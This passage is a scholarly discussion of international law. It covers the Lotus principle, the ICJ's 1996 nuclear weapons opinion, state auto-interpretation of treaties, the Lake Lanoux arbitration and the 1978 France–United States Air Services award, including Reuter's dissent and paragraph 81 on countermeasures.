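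The judges disagreed in their individual opinions about what followed from the Court's uncertainty. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the French judge Gilbert Guillaume reasoned that if the law gave states no guidance in extreme cases, they remained "free to act as they think fit". He concluded that the Court had implicitly recognised policies of deterrence as lawful. Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, drew the opposite conclusion from the text his vote had carried. He wrote that the Permanent Court had given Turkey a green light because it found no reason for a red one, whereas the Court in 1996 could give no signal either way. In his view, states could not treat the lack of a signal as permission. He thought the Lotus judgment belonged to a time when international law did little more than keep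 independent states from interfering with one another.

Bedjaoui has the better argument. Guillaume's view depends on the law being silent, but the Court found rules that applied and could not tell whether they allowed an exception. One reason it gave was a lack of facts, which does not create a gap in the law.

Vöhringer similarly defends the Lotus principle by arguing that it did not apply, because the Court had already found a general prohibition. But this makes the Court's hesitation harder to explain. Once a general prohibition exists, a state relying on an exception should have to establish it, and nobody had established one for extreme self-defence. On that reasoning, the Court should have found use in those circumstances unlawful.

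Other judges thought the Court should not have left the matter open. Rosalyn Higgins called the *non liquet* unnecessary and wrong in law. Stephen Schwebel, the American vice-president, thought the Court would have done better to give no opinion than to conclude that the law had nothing to say. Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia defended the result, arguing that the Court was giving advice, not deciding a dispute, and so could not fill a gap or improve an imperfect law. The seven judges who voted against the main answer did so for different reasons. Guillaume thought that international law could not deny a state these weapons as a last resort, while Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma considered their use unlawful in all circumstances.

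Koroma also objected that the Court had made states that might use nuclear weapons the judges of whether they could lawfully do so. In a dissent published with the opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996), Mohamed Shahabuddeen likewise warned that, on the usual view of the Lotus case, readers could infer that states were to decide for themselves whether a particular use was lawful. Even if a court leaves that question open, a government choosing whether to fire a weapon has to answer it.

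The judges continued to argue over the principle. In a later case on nuclear disarmament, Cançado Trindade (2016) used a section of his opinion to rebut the "so-called Lotus 'principle'".

### "Not prohibited" and "permitted"

The third step depends on what "permitted" means. If it means only that the state breaks no rule, the step is correct but adds nothing. If it means that the state has a right that others must respect, the lack of a prohibition does not establish that right. Two later cases depended partly on this difference.

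In 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Belgium had no connection with the alleged crimes but claimed universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain grave crimes wherever they occur. The International Court of Justice ruled against Belgium in 2002 because serving foreign ministers are immune from such warrants. It did not decide whether Belgium could claim universal jurisdiction.

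Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal discussed that issue in a joint separate opinion. They associated the Lotus passage with an era of "laissez-faire in international relations" that other tendencies had "significantly overtaken", as Vöhringer quotes them. Yet they used something like its method, because they did not demand a specific permission. They found that state practice neither clearly accepted nor rejected universal jurisdiction, and concluded that a state could exercise it if it observed certain safeguards to protect the other state. These included respecting immunities and first offering the accused person's own state the chance to prosecute. Guillaume, who had argued in 1996 that states were free where the law was silent, rejected universal jurisdiction of this kind in his own opinion.

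The second case concerned Kosovo, whose leaders declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The Court took this to mean whether international law prohibited the declaration. In 2010 it found no prohibition that applied and held by ten votes to four that the declaration had not violated international law. It declined to decide whether Kosovo had a right to independence, explaining that an act can be consistent with international law without being the exercise of a right.

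The German judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but objected to its method. He thought the Court had moved straight from the absence of a prohibition to the conclusion that the declaration was in accordance with the law, an approach he called "redolent of nineteenth-century positivism". In his view, international law might merely tolerate an act that is "not prohibited", be deliberately neutral about it, or positively allow it, and the General Assembly deserved to know which applied. The majority could reply that it had claimed only that there was no violation. Simma's point still matters to anyone who relies on the opinion, because reading "no violation" as "a right to secede" adds something the Court did not say.

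If a state has a right to do something, other states have a duty not to prevent it, but they may have no such duty if the act is only not prohibited. They can then respond with retorsion, and the state has no legal ground for complaint.

### When two states are both free

A presumption of freedom is most useful when an act affects only the state that performs it, but many disputes arise because one state's act harms another.

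Suppose state A seeds clouds so that rain falls on its own farms. State B, which lies downwind, gets less rain and loses its harvest. The two have no treaty on the subject, and a 1977 convention on environmental modification covers only military and other hostile uses. A argues that nothing prohibits it from seeding clouds over its own territory. B answers that it is independent too, and that it never agreed to let a neighbour decide how much rain it gets. Each state can quote the sentence from 1927 against the other, because a court would restrict A's independence by ordering it to stop and B's by telling it to accept the loss.

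A defender of the principle could answer that A has no duty to stop seeding clouds and B has no duty to refrain from seeding them too. That answer is consistent, but it leaves the two states to compete for the rain, and the one with more aircraft will probably get it. A court could not use it to decide whose interest the law protects.

The Lotus case had the same structure. The majority had Turkey's independence in mind, and Loder had France's.

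Hertogen proposed a solution in *Letting Lotus Bloom* (2015). She emphasised that the Permanent Court had described states as "co-existing independent communities" and had named regulating their co-existence as one purpose of international law. On her reading, a state's freedom has to be compatible with the equal independence of others, so the judgment does not support a freedom to do anything that no explicit rule forbids. Talmon's outline of the subject similarly treats the freedom of other states as an inherent limit on a state's freedom of action. This reading fits the 1927 text better than the popular version does, since the Permanent Court immediately added that a state may not use its power on another's territory. But a court would still need a rule about harm to draw the line between A and B.

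International law has such a rule, which arbitrators developed in a dispute over a smelter at Trail in Canada. Its fumes had damaged crops and forests across the border in the United States. The tribunal had no earlier international decision on air pollution to follow, so it took guidance from US Supreme Court cases between American states, as the two governments had authorised it to do. In 1941 it held that no state has the right to let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal filled the gap by analogy instead of presuming that Canada was free, which is close to what Lauterpacht recommended.

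The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. State B could rely on this obligation, but it would still have to show that the seeding caused the drought and that lost rain counts as environmental harm.

### Doubtful limits in treaties that exist

Lawyers often cite the Lotus principle in disputes about what a treaty means, but they are usually relying on restrictive interpretation, the disputed maxim that treaty limits on sovereignty should be read narrowly. The Lotus principle applies when nobody can find a rule, so it doesn't settle how far an existing rule goes.

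An early source of the maxim is the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. In 1921 Germany turned away the *Wimbledon*, an English steamer carrying munitions to Danzig for Poland, because Poland and Soviet Russia were still formally at war and Germany wished to remain neutral. Germany argued that the treaty could not have taken away its right to act as a neutral.

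The Permanent Court accepted that a clause limiting a state's sovereignty might have to be read narrowly if its meaning was in doubt. But it refused to read the clause so narrowly as to contradict the plain terms, and it ruled against Germany. It also rejected the idea that a state gives up its sovereignty when it accepts an obligation. In the passage that Talmon reproduces, it called the right to enter into such engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty".

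The Permanent Court narrowed the maxim further in 1929. Poland argued that an international commission for the river Oder had no powers over tributaries inside Poland. It said that if the treaty was unclear, the Court should choose the reading that least restricted Poland's freedom. The Court answered that it could do so only if the parties' intention was still doubtful after it had weighed every other relevant consideration. It then ruled against Poland, relying on the common interest of all the states along the river.

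In 2009 the International Court of Justice declined to start from the maxim. An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over part of the San Juan River and Costa Rica a permanent right of free navigation on it *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua read the Spanish phrase as "with articles of trade", which would have excluded boats carrying tourists, while Costa Rica read it as "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that the right should be read narrowly because it limited Nicaragua's sovereignty.

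In its judgment on navigational rights, the Court agreed that limits on a state's sovereignty over its territory should not be presumed. It held, however, that this was no reason to read an existing limit narrowly, and that a clause setting one must be interpreted like any other. The treaty had granted Nicaragua's sovereignty over the river and Costa Rica's right of navigation together, and ranked neither above the other. The Court adopted Costa Rica's reading and held that its boats could carry paying tourists. The right did not extend to Costa Rica's police vessels, and Nicaragua could regulate traffic on the river so long as its rules were reasonable and did not discriminate or substantially impede navigation.

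The Court's approach also avoids favouring one party. A treaty limit on one state is usually a benefit that another state bargained for. In 1938, in a passage that Talmon quotes, the House of Lords described each state as accepting "some subtraction from its full sovereignty in return for similar concessions". If judges always read such limits narrowly, they would reduce what each side received. Under a treaty like that of 1858, which limits only one party, a narrow reading would favour that party.

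A treaty can also be silent on a detail of a subject it covers. The agreement in the Air Services dispute, for example, did not address whether an airline could change to a smaller aircraft in a third country. Such silence may mean that the parties left the matter to each state, assumed an answer, or tried to agree and failed. Weiss and the majority disagreed over this kind of silence in the Lausanne convention. Lawyers therefore have to interpret the treaty before they know whether the Lotus principle applies.

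## Each state's right to interpret its own obligations

When no court has jurisdiction, the states themselves have to interpret the treaty. This practice is usually called autointerpretation, the name the American lawyer Leo Gross gave it in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953). No body has general authority to declare what international law is, how it applies to a dispute or what sanction should follow. Gross therefore argued that if the states in a dispute cannot agree on these points, each has a right to interpret the law for itself.

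Gross wrote that a state's own interpretation of its obligations is not a "decision" and is neither final nor binding on the other parties. Watson (1977), in *Autointerpretation, Competence, and the Continuing Validity of Article 2(7)*, refers readers to Gross's essay for the distinction between autointerpretation and "autodecision". A state claims a power of autodecision when it treats its own reading as having settled the matter for everyone.

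All the parties to a treaty have this right, so they can reach different conclusions. The International Court of Justice accepted this in 1951, when it advised on the Genocide Convention. Some states had joined with reservations, which are statements that exclude or change certain articles for the state making them, and other states had objected. The Court advised that a reservation had to be compatible with the object and purpose of the convention, and that each party would assess this "individually and from its own standpoint" (quoted in Talmon). One government could therefore regard a state as a party to the convention while another did not.

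States can hardly avoid interpreting treaties. Haraszti (1973), in *Some Fundamental Problems of the Law of Treaties*, rejects the old maxim that a clear text needs no interpretation, because officials must work out what a provision means before they can tell whether it covers a case. Countries differ over who interprets them. A Prussian decree of 1823 required judges to follow the foreign office's reading of a treaty, and an amendment lifted that requirement twenty years later. *Grounds for the Application of International Rules of Interpretation in National Courts* notes that other states may accept a national court's reading more readily than a ministry's, because they expect courts to be independent. But a national court is still an organ of one party, and Haraszti insists that its reading does not bind the others.

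### Interpretations that bind other states

An authentic interpretation is one that all the parties to a treaty make together. In the visa example, A and B could exchange notes stating that a "short visit" includes one spent working remotely for an employer at home. According to Haraszti, the parties need not follow any rules of interpretation. They may decide on political grounds, and may even add something new and apply it retroactively, because they were always free to change their treaty. If only some of the parties agree on an interpretation, it binds only them. In 1909, for example, France and Germany agreed on a reading of the Act of Algeciras, a treaty on Morocco that thirteen states had signed.

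The classic authority is the Permanent Court's 1923 *Jaworzina* opinion, which concerned a dispute between Poland and Czechoslovakia over their frontier in the Tatra mountains. A conference of Allied ambassadors had dealt with the frontier in 1920. The Court said that the right to interpret a legal rule authoritatively belongs only to "the person or body who has power to modify or suppress it". If this applies to treaties, one party cannot give a final interpretation alone, since A cannot amend the visa treaty without B.

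In *Jaworzina*, however, the Court was discussing whether a conference could interpret its own earlier decision, not a treaty, as Zarbiyev (2023) points out in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making*. He finds no instrument that specifies how much weight anyone's interpretation of a treaty carries. Lawyers long thought it too obvious to need stating that the parties' joint interpretations are conclusive, and the Vienna Convention does not state it. In 2018 the International Law Commission concluded that agreements between the parties on interpretation "are not necessarily legally binding", which Zarbiyev regards as a quiet revolution. The Commission was addressing interpretations that all the parties share, so its conclusion does not help a state that wants its own interpretation to bind the others.

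States can remove the doubt by writing a rule into the treaty. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, a commission of the three governments could issue interpretations that bound the tribunals hearing investors' claims. In *Authentic Interpretations and International Courts*, Polzin (2019) finds similar clauses in later trade agreements.

Judicial interpretation comes from a court or tribunal and is binding. A decision of the International Court of Justice binds only the parties to the case, under Article 59 of the Court's statute. Hernández observes in *Interpretative Authority and the International Judiciary* that other states and courts still tend to follow judges' reasoning closely. A body that states have not authorised to make binding interpretations cannot acquire that power by claiming it. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts who monitor a human rights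 treaty, drafted a comment stating that its views on individual complaints were legally binding. According to Zarbiyev, several governments objected, the United States called the draft an "extraordinary assertion of authority", and the Committee dropped the passage.

The word "authentic" can mislead readers of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who used it for interpretation by any organ that applies the law, including a judge. In his sense, a court's interpretation is authentic even when the parties dislike it.

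### The water of Lake Lanoux

In 1957, an arbitral tribunal described the right of self-interpretation while deciding a dispute between France and Spain. Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, drains into the river Carol, which flows into Spain and irrigates farmland there. France planned to send the lake's water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity, then return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel upstream of the Spanish users. Spain argued that an 1866 boundary treaty and its additional act required France to get Spain's agreement first.

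The tribunal ruled for France. It found that France had to inform Spain, negotiate in good faith and take Spanish interests into account, but that neither the treaty nor custom required Spain's consent. Requiring consent would have given Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory.

The tribunal also said that each state must assess, reasonably and in good faith, the situations and rules that involve it in a dispute. If its assessment contradicts another state's, the two normally negotiate or turn to a third party. But neither has to suspend the exercise of its jurisdiction merely because the other objects, unless it has undertaken to do so. A state that goes ahead will be responsible for the breach if it later proves to have exceeded its rights.

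This supports Gross on both points. France could act on its own reading without waiting for Spain, but the arbitrators gave that reading no special weight and examined the treaty for themselves. The passage is also narrower than it sounds, because France proposed to build on French soil and give back the water it took. The tribunal therefore had no reason to consider whether a state may enforce its reading against another state.

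### Whether a state may judge its own cause

In *Compulsory Adjudication of International Disputes*, Kelsen wrote that if states neither agree nor go to arbitration, each decides for itself whether the other has violated its rights. The state that considers itself injured may then use reprisals or war to enforce what it believes the law to be. He was writing in 1943, before the UN Charter prohibited the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

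Kelsen nevertheless insisted that international law was a legal order. Edwards (2025), in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*, traces his reasoning to his picture of early societies that had neither courts nor police. If someone killed a member of a family, the relatives could take revenge when custom allowed it. Because custom authorised the revenge, Kelsen regarded the avenger as an organ of the community, much like a police officer today. He thought the same of a state that takes reprisals against a lawbreaker. On this account, international law is decentralised, and states themselves do the work that courts and police do inside a state.

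Lauterpacht objected that nobody should be the judge in their own cause. The Permanent Court had applied this maxim in 1925, when Britain and Turkey disputed the frontier between Turkey and Iraq. The Council of the League of Nations had to decide unanimously, and the Court advised that the two states' votes did not count towards unanimity. In his 1933 book, Lauterpacht argued that a state contradicts itself if it relies on a legal right but refuses to let anyone else assess whether it has that right. He considered a judge with power to decide disputed rights more essential to law than many clear rules.

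An episode in Haraszti's book shows why he worried. Hungary and Romania disagreed over Article 250 of the 1920 Trianon peace treaty, and each government asked eminent international lawyers for an opinion. Each government's lawyers concluded that the treaty favoured that government. The governments then published the opinions as books without mentioning that they had commissioned them.

Kelsen's supporters can reply that he, like Lauterpacht, wanted states to hand such questions to an international court, and thought the rule of law would advance very slowly until they did. But he thought law still existed in the meantime. States perform thousands of obligations every day that no court could enforce, and it would be odd to say that these are not legal obligations. The maxim about judges also does not help a border officer deciding whether to admit a traveller.

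Lauterpacht's side has a good objection to the idea that states act as organs of the community. Suppose state A takes countermeasures against state B for a breach that B denies, and B retaliates because it considers A's measures unlawful. Each claims to be acting for the community against the other. Kelsen could say that only the state that is right about the law is authorised, but no one in his system can decide which state that is. He expected this to change as international law developed central institutions. Edwards shows that this expectation rested partly on a theory of social evolution that Kelsen had modelled on a now discredited biological law. Kelsen also admitted that he had chosen his interpretation of international law partly to encourage the development of such institutions. That development has not gone very far, since fewer than half of UN members accept the compulsory jurisdiction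 of the International Court of Justice.

Gross's distinction removes much of the disagreement. A judge's ruling binds the loser, but a state that merely interprets a treaty for itself does not claim to bind the other state. Lauterpacht's maxim is therefore a decisive objection to autodecision but a weak one to auto-interpretation. The objection becomes stronger again when a state starts to enforce its reading, because the other state then suffers the consequences even if the reading is wrong.

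### Freedom to act and authority to interpret

The Lotus principle can seem to imply auto-interpretation. If nobody may presume a restriction on a state, then a state that sees no restriction may consider itself free, and seemingly no other state can tell it otherwise.

The last step does not follow, because the Lotus principle concerns what the law contains, not who has the authority to interpret it. A driver may park wherever no rule forbids it, but this does not entitle the driver to decide conclusively whether there is a rule. If Turkey's freedom had included that authority in 1927, the Permanent Court could have accepted Turkey's view that no rule prohibited the prosecution, without having to search for one.

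Auto-interpretation does not depend on the Lotus principle either, because the right to interpret comes from the lack of a judge. If the Permanent Court had accepted the French view that Turkey needed a permission, states would still have disagreed about which permissions exist. Where no court had jurisdiction, each state would still have had to decide for itself whether it had a permission.

The Lotus principle even counts against giving one state's reading special authority. If Turkey's reading bound France, France would be under a restriction it had never accepted, and the principle forbids presuming such restrictions.

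The Permanent Court's remark that the rules binding states come from their own free will does little to support the inference. A state presumably knows its own will better than a foreign judge does, but a treaty expresses what its parties agreed, not what one of them privately wanted. Berner (2016), in *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law*, calls the parties' intention "objectivised", meaning that an interpreter constructs it from the text and the circumstances. A single state has even less control over custom than over a treaty.

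The Lake Lanoux tribunal treated a state's freedom of action separately from its right to interpret its own obligations. It described territorial sovereignty as a presumption that gives way to any international obligation and to nothing else, and it described each state's right to assess the rules in a separate passage. Talmon separates them similarly in his course outline, listing the *Lotus* passage under freedom of action and auto-interpretation under the decentralised character of international law.

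The principle can still influence how a state reads the law. If a government has looked carefully for a prohibition and found none, the principle gives it some support for going ahead. But the principle does not excuse the breach if the government has overlooked a rule.

### Good faith and the Vienna rules

A state may interpret its own treaty obligations, but Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires it to do so in good faith. Article 26 requires it to perform its treaties in good faith too. Lukashuk, in *The Principle Pacta Sunt Servanda and the Nature of Obligation*, treats the duty to perform treaties as part of a wider duty that also covers how states exercise their rights.

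Before the Convention, lawyers could choose from many maxims for interpreting treaties. In 1949 the UN's Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, described the field as "overgrown with the weed of technical rules of construction", which states used on both sides of the same argument. Berner thinks the Convention got rid of most of these rules. Lawyers regard the Convention's own rules on interpretation as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined it.

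Article 31 requires the interpreter to give the words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and certain agreements and documents connected with the treaty's conclusion. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the meaning, later practice that shows they agree on it, and any relevant rules of international law that apply between them. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use the drafting history to confirm the result, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

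In the dispute over remote workers, the ordinary meaning of "visit" is a stay that ends, which favours A. If the preamble refers only to tourism, that favours B. If B's officers had knowingly admitted remote workers for ten years, and both governments had treated this as what the treaty required, that would be strong evidence for A. If the text still seemed ambiguous, the two states could check the negotiating records and might find that the drafters had deleted a clause excluding visitors who work.

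Good faith rules out some readings of this treaty. B could not adopt an interpretation that its own officials believed to be wrong, or insist that "visits" excludes remote work for A's citizens but includes it for B's own. It could not define the word so narrowly that hardly anyone qualified. The Lake Lanoux tribunal also required states to assess rules reasonably, so a sincere belief is not enough if nothing in the treaty supports it.

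A state's bad faith is hard to prove. Spain feared that the works at Lake Lanoux would let France cut off the water whenever it liked. The tribunal answered that bad faith is not presumed, and gave weight to France's assurances that it would return the full amount of water.

### When two good-faith readings conflict

Two governments can follow all these rules and still disagree. The International Law Commission, which drafted them, did not rank the elements of Article 31, so A may honestly give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "visit" and B to the preamble.

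When two states interpret the same obligation differently, lawyers disagree about whether one of them must be wrong. Kelsen thought that a legal text is a frame that allows several meanings, and that whoever applies it chooses among them. Lauterpacht, in a passage Hernández quotes, described interpretation as "discovering the intention of the parties", which suggests that there is usually an intention to discover. Kelsen's view is more realistic about vague words, but it makes a neutral decision-maker more important, because two states free to choose a meaning have no reason to choose the same one.

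If a tribunal has jurisdiction, neither government's reading binds it. Haraszti recounts a case about delivery terms attached to a commercial treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Each litigant produced an interpretation from its own ministry of foreign trade, but the arbitrators in Budapest set both aside and worked out the meaning themselves.

Without a tribunal, each state may continue to act on its own reading, but it still has duties towards the other. The UN Charter obliges both to seek a peaceful settlement. Where states have a duty to negotiate, they must do so seriously. The Lake Lanoux tribunal said a state would breach this duty by, for example, breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. A state can negotiate properly and still end up without an agreement.

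A state that disagrees with another's reading would also be wise to protest. The textbook writer Lassa Oppenheim thought that a party that failed to protest against a unilateral interpretation would be bound by it. Haraszti rejects this, and regards a protest as a precaution with no direct legal effect. Even if he is right, silence is risky, because later conduct is evidence of what the parties meant. If A says nothing for years while B turns remote workers away, a court might infer that A had accepted B's reading.

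A state that misinterprets its obligations in good faith can still breach them. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not make fault a general condition of a breach. If a court later adopts A's reading, B will have been in breach since it first turned remote workers away, even if it sincerely believed the treaty allowed it to do so.

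## The Air Services award of 1978

In 1978 three arbitrators had to consider whether a state may act against another on its own reading of a treaty, a question the Lake Lanoux tribunal did not have to address. The United States had threatened to ground a French air service because the two governments disagreed about what their aviation agreement allowed.

### From a change of aircraft to an arbitration

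France and the United States agreed in 1946 to let each other's airlines fly certain routes. In 1960 they added a route to Los Angeles via Montreal for French airlines and one between the West Coast and Paris via London for American airlines. Neither country's airlines could sell the shorter leg on its own, so an American airline could not pick up passengers in London who only wanted to go to Paris.

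Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) had flown the London route on and off until March 1975. On 20 February 1978 it told the French civil aviation authority that it would start again on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. A Boeing 747 would fly between the West Coast and London, and a smaller Boeing 727 between London and Paris. Airlines call this switch a "change of gauge". Damrosch, who had been one of the American government's lawyers in the case, explains in *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980) that it would have let Pan Am make the best use of its fleet.

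The French authority refused on 14 March. The 1946 agreement allowed changes of gauge in France and the United States but did not mention changes in third countries, so France concluded that it had never agreed to those. On 22 March the American embassy asked the French foreign ministry to reconsider, and weeks of diplomatic exchanges followed without result.

Pan Am flew anyway. The United Nations' text of the award, *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), records that on 1 and 2 May the French police considered the flights unlawful but only wrote reports about them. On 3 May they surrounded the Boeing 727 at Orly airport in Paris and told the captain to return to London without letting anyone off. Pan Am then suspended the service.

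The next day, 4 May, the United States proposed binding arbitration, on condition that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May, before France had replied, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American aviation, took the first step under Part 213 of its regulations by ordering Air France and another French airline, UTA, to file all their schedules for flights to and from the United States. According to Damrosch, where an aviation agreement existed, the Board could issue such an order only if it found that the foreign government had denied American airlines their rights or a fair opportunity to use them. The Board made that finding against France. It therefore acted on its own reading of France's obligations seven months before the arbitrators gave their decision.

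France accepted the principle of arbitration on 13 May but protested that the Board had acted before direct negotiations were exhausted. The two airlines tried and failed to have the order suspended, then filed their schedules on 30 May. On 31 May the Board issued a second order, under which Air France would lose its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am from changing aircraft in London. The American President had ten days to block this order but did not do so.

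The second order never took effect, because the two governments signed an agreement to arbitrate on 11 July, the day before the order was due to start. The Board had to cancel its orders at once. Until the award, Pan Am could run up to 95 flights between London and Paris in each direction. Damrosch explains that this let the airline fly on half the days between the start of the dispute and 10 December, the deadline for the award, so each government got half of what it wanted.

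The United States chose Thomas Ehrlich as an arbitrator and France chose Paul Reuter. Willem Riphagen, a Dutch scholar of international law, presided. The three heard the two governments in Geneva on 20 and 21 November and gave their award on 9 December.

The governments had asked the tribunal two questions. Question A was whether an American airline had the right to change to a smaller aircraft in London, and the answer would bind both states. Question B was whether the United States had had the right to act as it did under Part 213. The tribunal could answer Question B only in a non-binding advisory report, although the 1946 agreement required both states to use their "best efforts" to put such a report into effect.

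Each government objected to the tribunal deciding the question about that government's own conduct, and the tribunal unanimously rejected both objections. France argued that Pan Am should first finish its lawsuit in the French courts. The tribunal replied that the agreement gave the right to run the service to the United States itself, so the case did not depend on an airline's lawsuit. The United States argued that Air France had lost no flights and that there was nothing left to decide. The tribunal considered it irrelevant that the Board had later cancelled its orders, because Question B concerned what the United States had done before 11 July.

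### What the agreement allowed in London

The agreement's only clause on changes of gauge permitted them "when justified by economy of operation" at points in the territory of the two parties. The changes could not alter the long-range character of the service or conflict with the agreement's other standards, especially those on capacity (how many seats an airline could offer).

France argued that the clause, by allowing changes of gauge in French and American territory, excluded them everywhere else. It added that every state is sovereign over its airspace, so an agreement to admit foreign aircraft limits that sovereignty and should be interpreted restrictively. The United States argued that the clause restricted changes of gauge only in those two countries, so airlines were free to make them elsewhere. It pointed out that the agreement aimed at cheap air travel, and that American airlines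 had changed aircraft in third countries for years.

Both governments were defending a freedom to act where they saw no rule against it. France wanted to decide who entered its airspace, and the United States wanted its airlines to organise their flights outside France as they liked. Gilbert Guillaume, one of France's lawyers, later took the view as a judge in the 1996 nuclear weapons case that states are free where the law gives no guidance.

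The tribunal called both positions "extreme" and held that neither could be derived from the clause alone. It reached a provisional answer by reading the agreement as a whole, not by presuming freedom or favouring sovereignty. It then checked that answer against the circumstances in which the parties had negotiated and their conduct since.

The agreement did not cover most of an airline's decisions, including the type of aircraft and the number of crew. The two governments did not amend it when jets replaced propeller aircraft. The arbitrators inferred that the parties had regulated routes, fares and capacity and left nearly everything else to the airlines. They also thought it natural for each state to care more about what happened on its own territory than about what happened in London.

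Some changes of gauge in third countries therefore had to be lawful. If an aircraft broke down, the airline might have no replacement of the same size, and an airline flying round the world would have to change aircraft somewhere. But an airline could also abuse a change of gauge to carry more passengers than the capacity rules allowed, or to run what were in effect two separate services under one name. The tribunal's test was whether the service was continuous from its starting point to its destination. Nobody could board in London for Paris, so the flight would almost certainly carry fewer passengers after London, and a smaller aircraft made sense.

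The tribunal held, by two votes to one, that an American airline could change to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, and to a larger one on the way back, provided that the service was continuous. The United States won, although it did not get the unlimited freedom to change aircraft that it had claimed.

One passage in the reasoning resembles the Lotus principle. The tribunal wrote that activities in the parties' own territories generally need specific authorisation, while activities in third countries are "generally permitted absent a specific prohibition". But it based these defaults on the 1944 Chicago Convention, the basic treaty on civil aviation, under which it thought states had left most matters unregulated. It did not derive them from the independence of states. This supports Wani's view that the default rule depends on the subject, since the tribunal found two different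 defaults within one aviation agreement.

The tribunal gave less weight to past practice than the United States had hoped. American airlines had changed aircraft in third countries under the 1946 agreement, and thousands of times under agreements with other states. The arbitrators said only that neither record contradicted their conclusion, and they had not had time to examine the other agreements one by one.

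### Reuter on gaps that states leave on purpose

Reuter dissented on Question A. He accepted that a tribunal may sometimes fill a gap in a treaty with principles it draws from the rest of the text, but only if there is specific and consistent evidence that the parties wanted this. He thought whether a tribunal could do so depended on why the gap was there. The negotiators may have overlooked the point, failed to foresee a new development, or not wanted to go into detail. Or they may have known that they disagreed and signed anyway.

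In this last case, Reuter argued, only the parties can settle the matter, by a later agreement, and a tribunal that does it for them is legislating "under the cloak of general principles". He thought the 1946 clause was such a case. It dealt with changes of gauge in some detail, so a reader would expect a rule on third countries, but there is none. The United States had wanted as much flexibility as possible, and European states that could not use it had resisted.

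Reuter found an answer in other rules, which applied until the parties agreed on something. Here these were the rules of the Chicago Convention, which gives each state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, so Pan Am needed French consent. This is close to the French position, but Reuter based it on a treaty in force rather than a presumption in favour of sovereignty.

Reuter also denied that France could refuse as it pleased, because the 1946 agreement committed both governments to close collaboration. France had to negotiate seriously, and could withhold consent only if the change upset the balance of concessions between the two countries or put its legitimate interests in serious jeopardy. Many changes of gauge would do neither, and Reuter thought airlines were entitled to make those. In the United Nations text of his opinion, he notes that France had allowed changes in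 Rome and Barcelona, where one smaller aircraft replaced a larger one. It had objected at Shannon in Ireland, where the airline wanted to spread passengers over several aircraft.

Reuter's general point about deliberate gaps is persuasive, because an arbitrator should not impose a concession that a state refused in negotiations. The evidence that this gap was deliberate is weaker. Neither government found any negotiating record on changes of gauge in third countries, and the tribunal saw no sign that they had discussed the subject in more than thirty years. Reuter inferred that the governments had disagreed from the structure of the clause and from what each side had wanted at the time. The majority looked at the agreement that Britain and the United States had signed in Bermuda a few months earlier. Britain had wanted a veto over changes of gauge, the United States had opposed one, and they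 had compromised on a clause that dealt only with their own territories. The majority considered that compromise consistent with its answer, but France had not signed the Bermuda agreement, so this is only indirect evidence of what France accepted.

The majority and Reuter differ less in practice than the vote suggests. Under either view, an airline could usually put its passengers on one smaller aircraft but could not split a service into several. They differ over who had to act first, since the majority would let Pan Am fly and require France to show that the service was not continuous, whereas Reuter would make Pan Am wait while the governments negotiated.

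### Paragraph 81

On Question B, France argued that it had not broken the agreement, so the United States had nothing to retaliate against. It said that even if it had, the United States should first have made a formal demand and used the arbitration clause, and that the response was excessive. The United States answered that France had broken the agreement at Orly, and that the rule about trying other remedies first applied only to armed reprisals. It added that a state would have little reason to cooperate in a quick arbitration if the other side could not retaliate in the meantime.

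The tribunal judged the American measures on the assumption that France had broken the agreement, which helps explain why the vote on Question B was unanimous. Reuter thought Pan Am had needed French consent, but he could still agree that the United States would have been entitled to respond if France was in breach.

The award is famous for a statement in paragraph 81, which begins "Under the rules of present-day international law". The arbitrators were therefore describing the law of 1978 rather than something inherent in statehood. The equally authoritative French text refers to "general" international law, meaning the rules that apply between states that have not agreed on anything more specific.

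The tribunal's statement in paragraph 81 holds "unless the contrary results from special obligations arising under particular treaties", and the tribunal mentioned the procedures of international organisations in particular. Two states can therefore agree that a court or a council will decide what their treaty requires, and neither can then cite paragraph 81 to escape that agreement. Readers can easily miss this exception. IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case*, an extract for law students, leaves out the first sentence of paragraph 81 and begins with the right to respond.

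Lawyers often quote the next clause, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States." In English, "establishes" could mean that a state's legal position is whatever the state declares it to be. The French verb is *apprécie*, "assesses", so in French the clause describes no more than auto-interpretation. The French version fits the rest of the award better, because France had assessed its own position in March 1978 and a majority of the arbitrators, after both governments had asked them to decide, found that assessment wrong.

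The second sentence lets a state act on its own reading of the law. If a situation "in one State's view" results in a breach by another state, the first state may "affirm its rights" through countermeasures. The French version is a little stronger, since *faire respecter son droit* means to make others respect one's right. Neither version obliges the other state to accept the first state's view.

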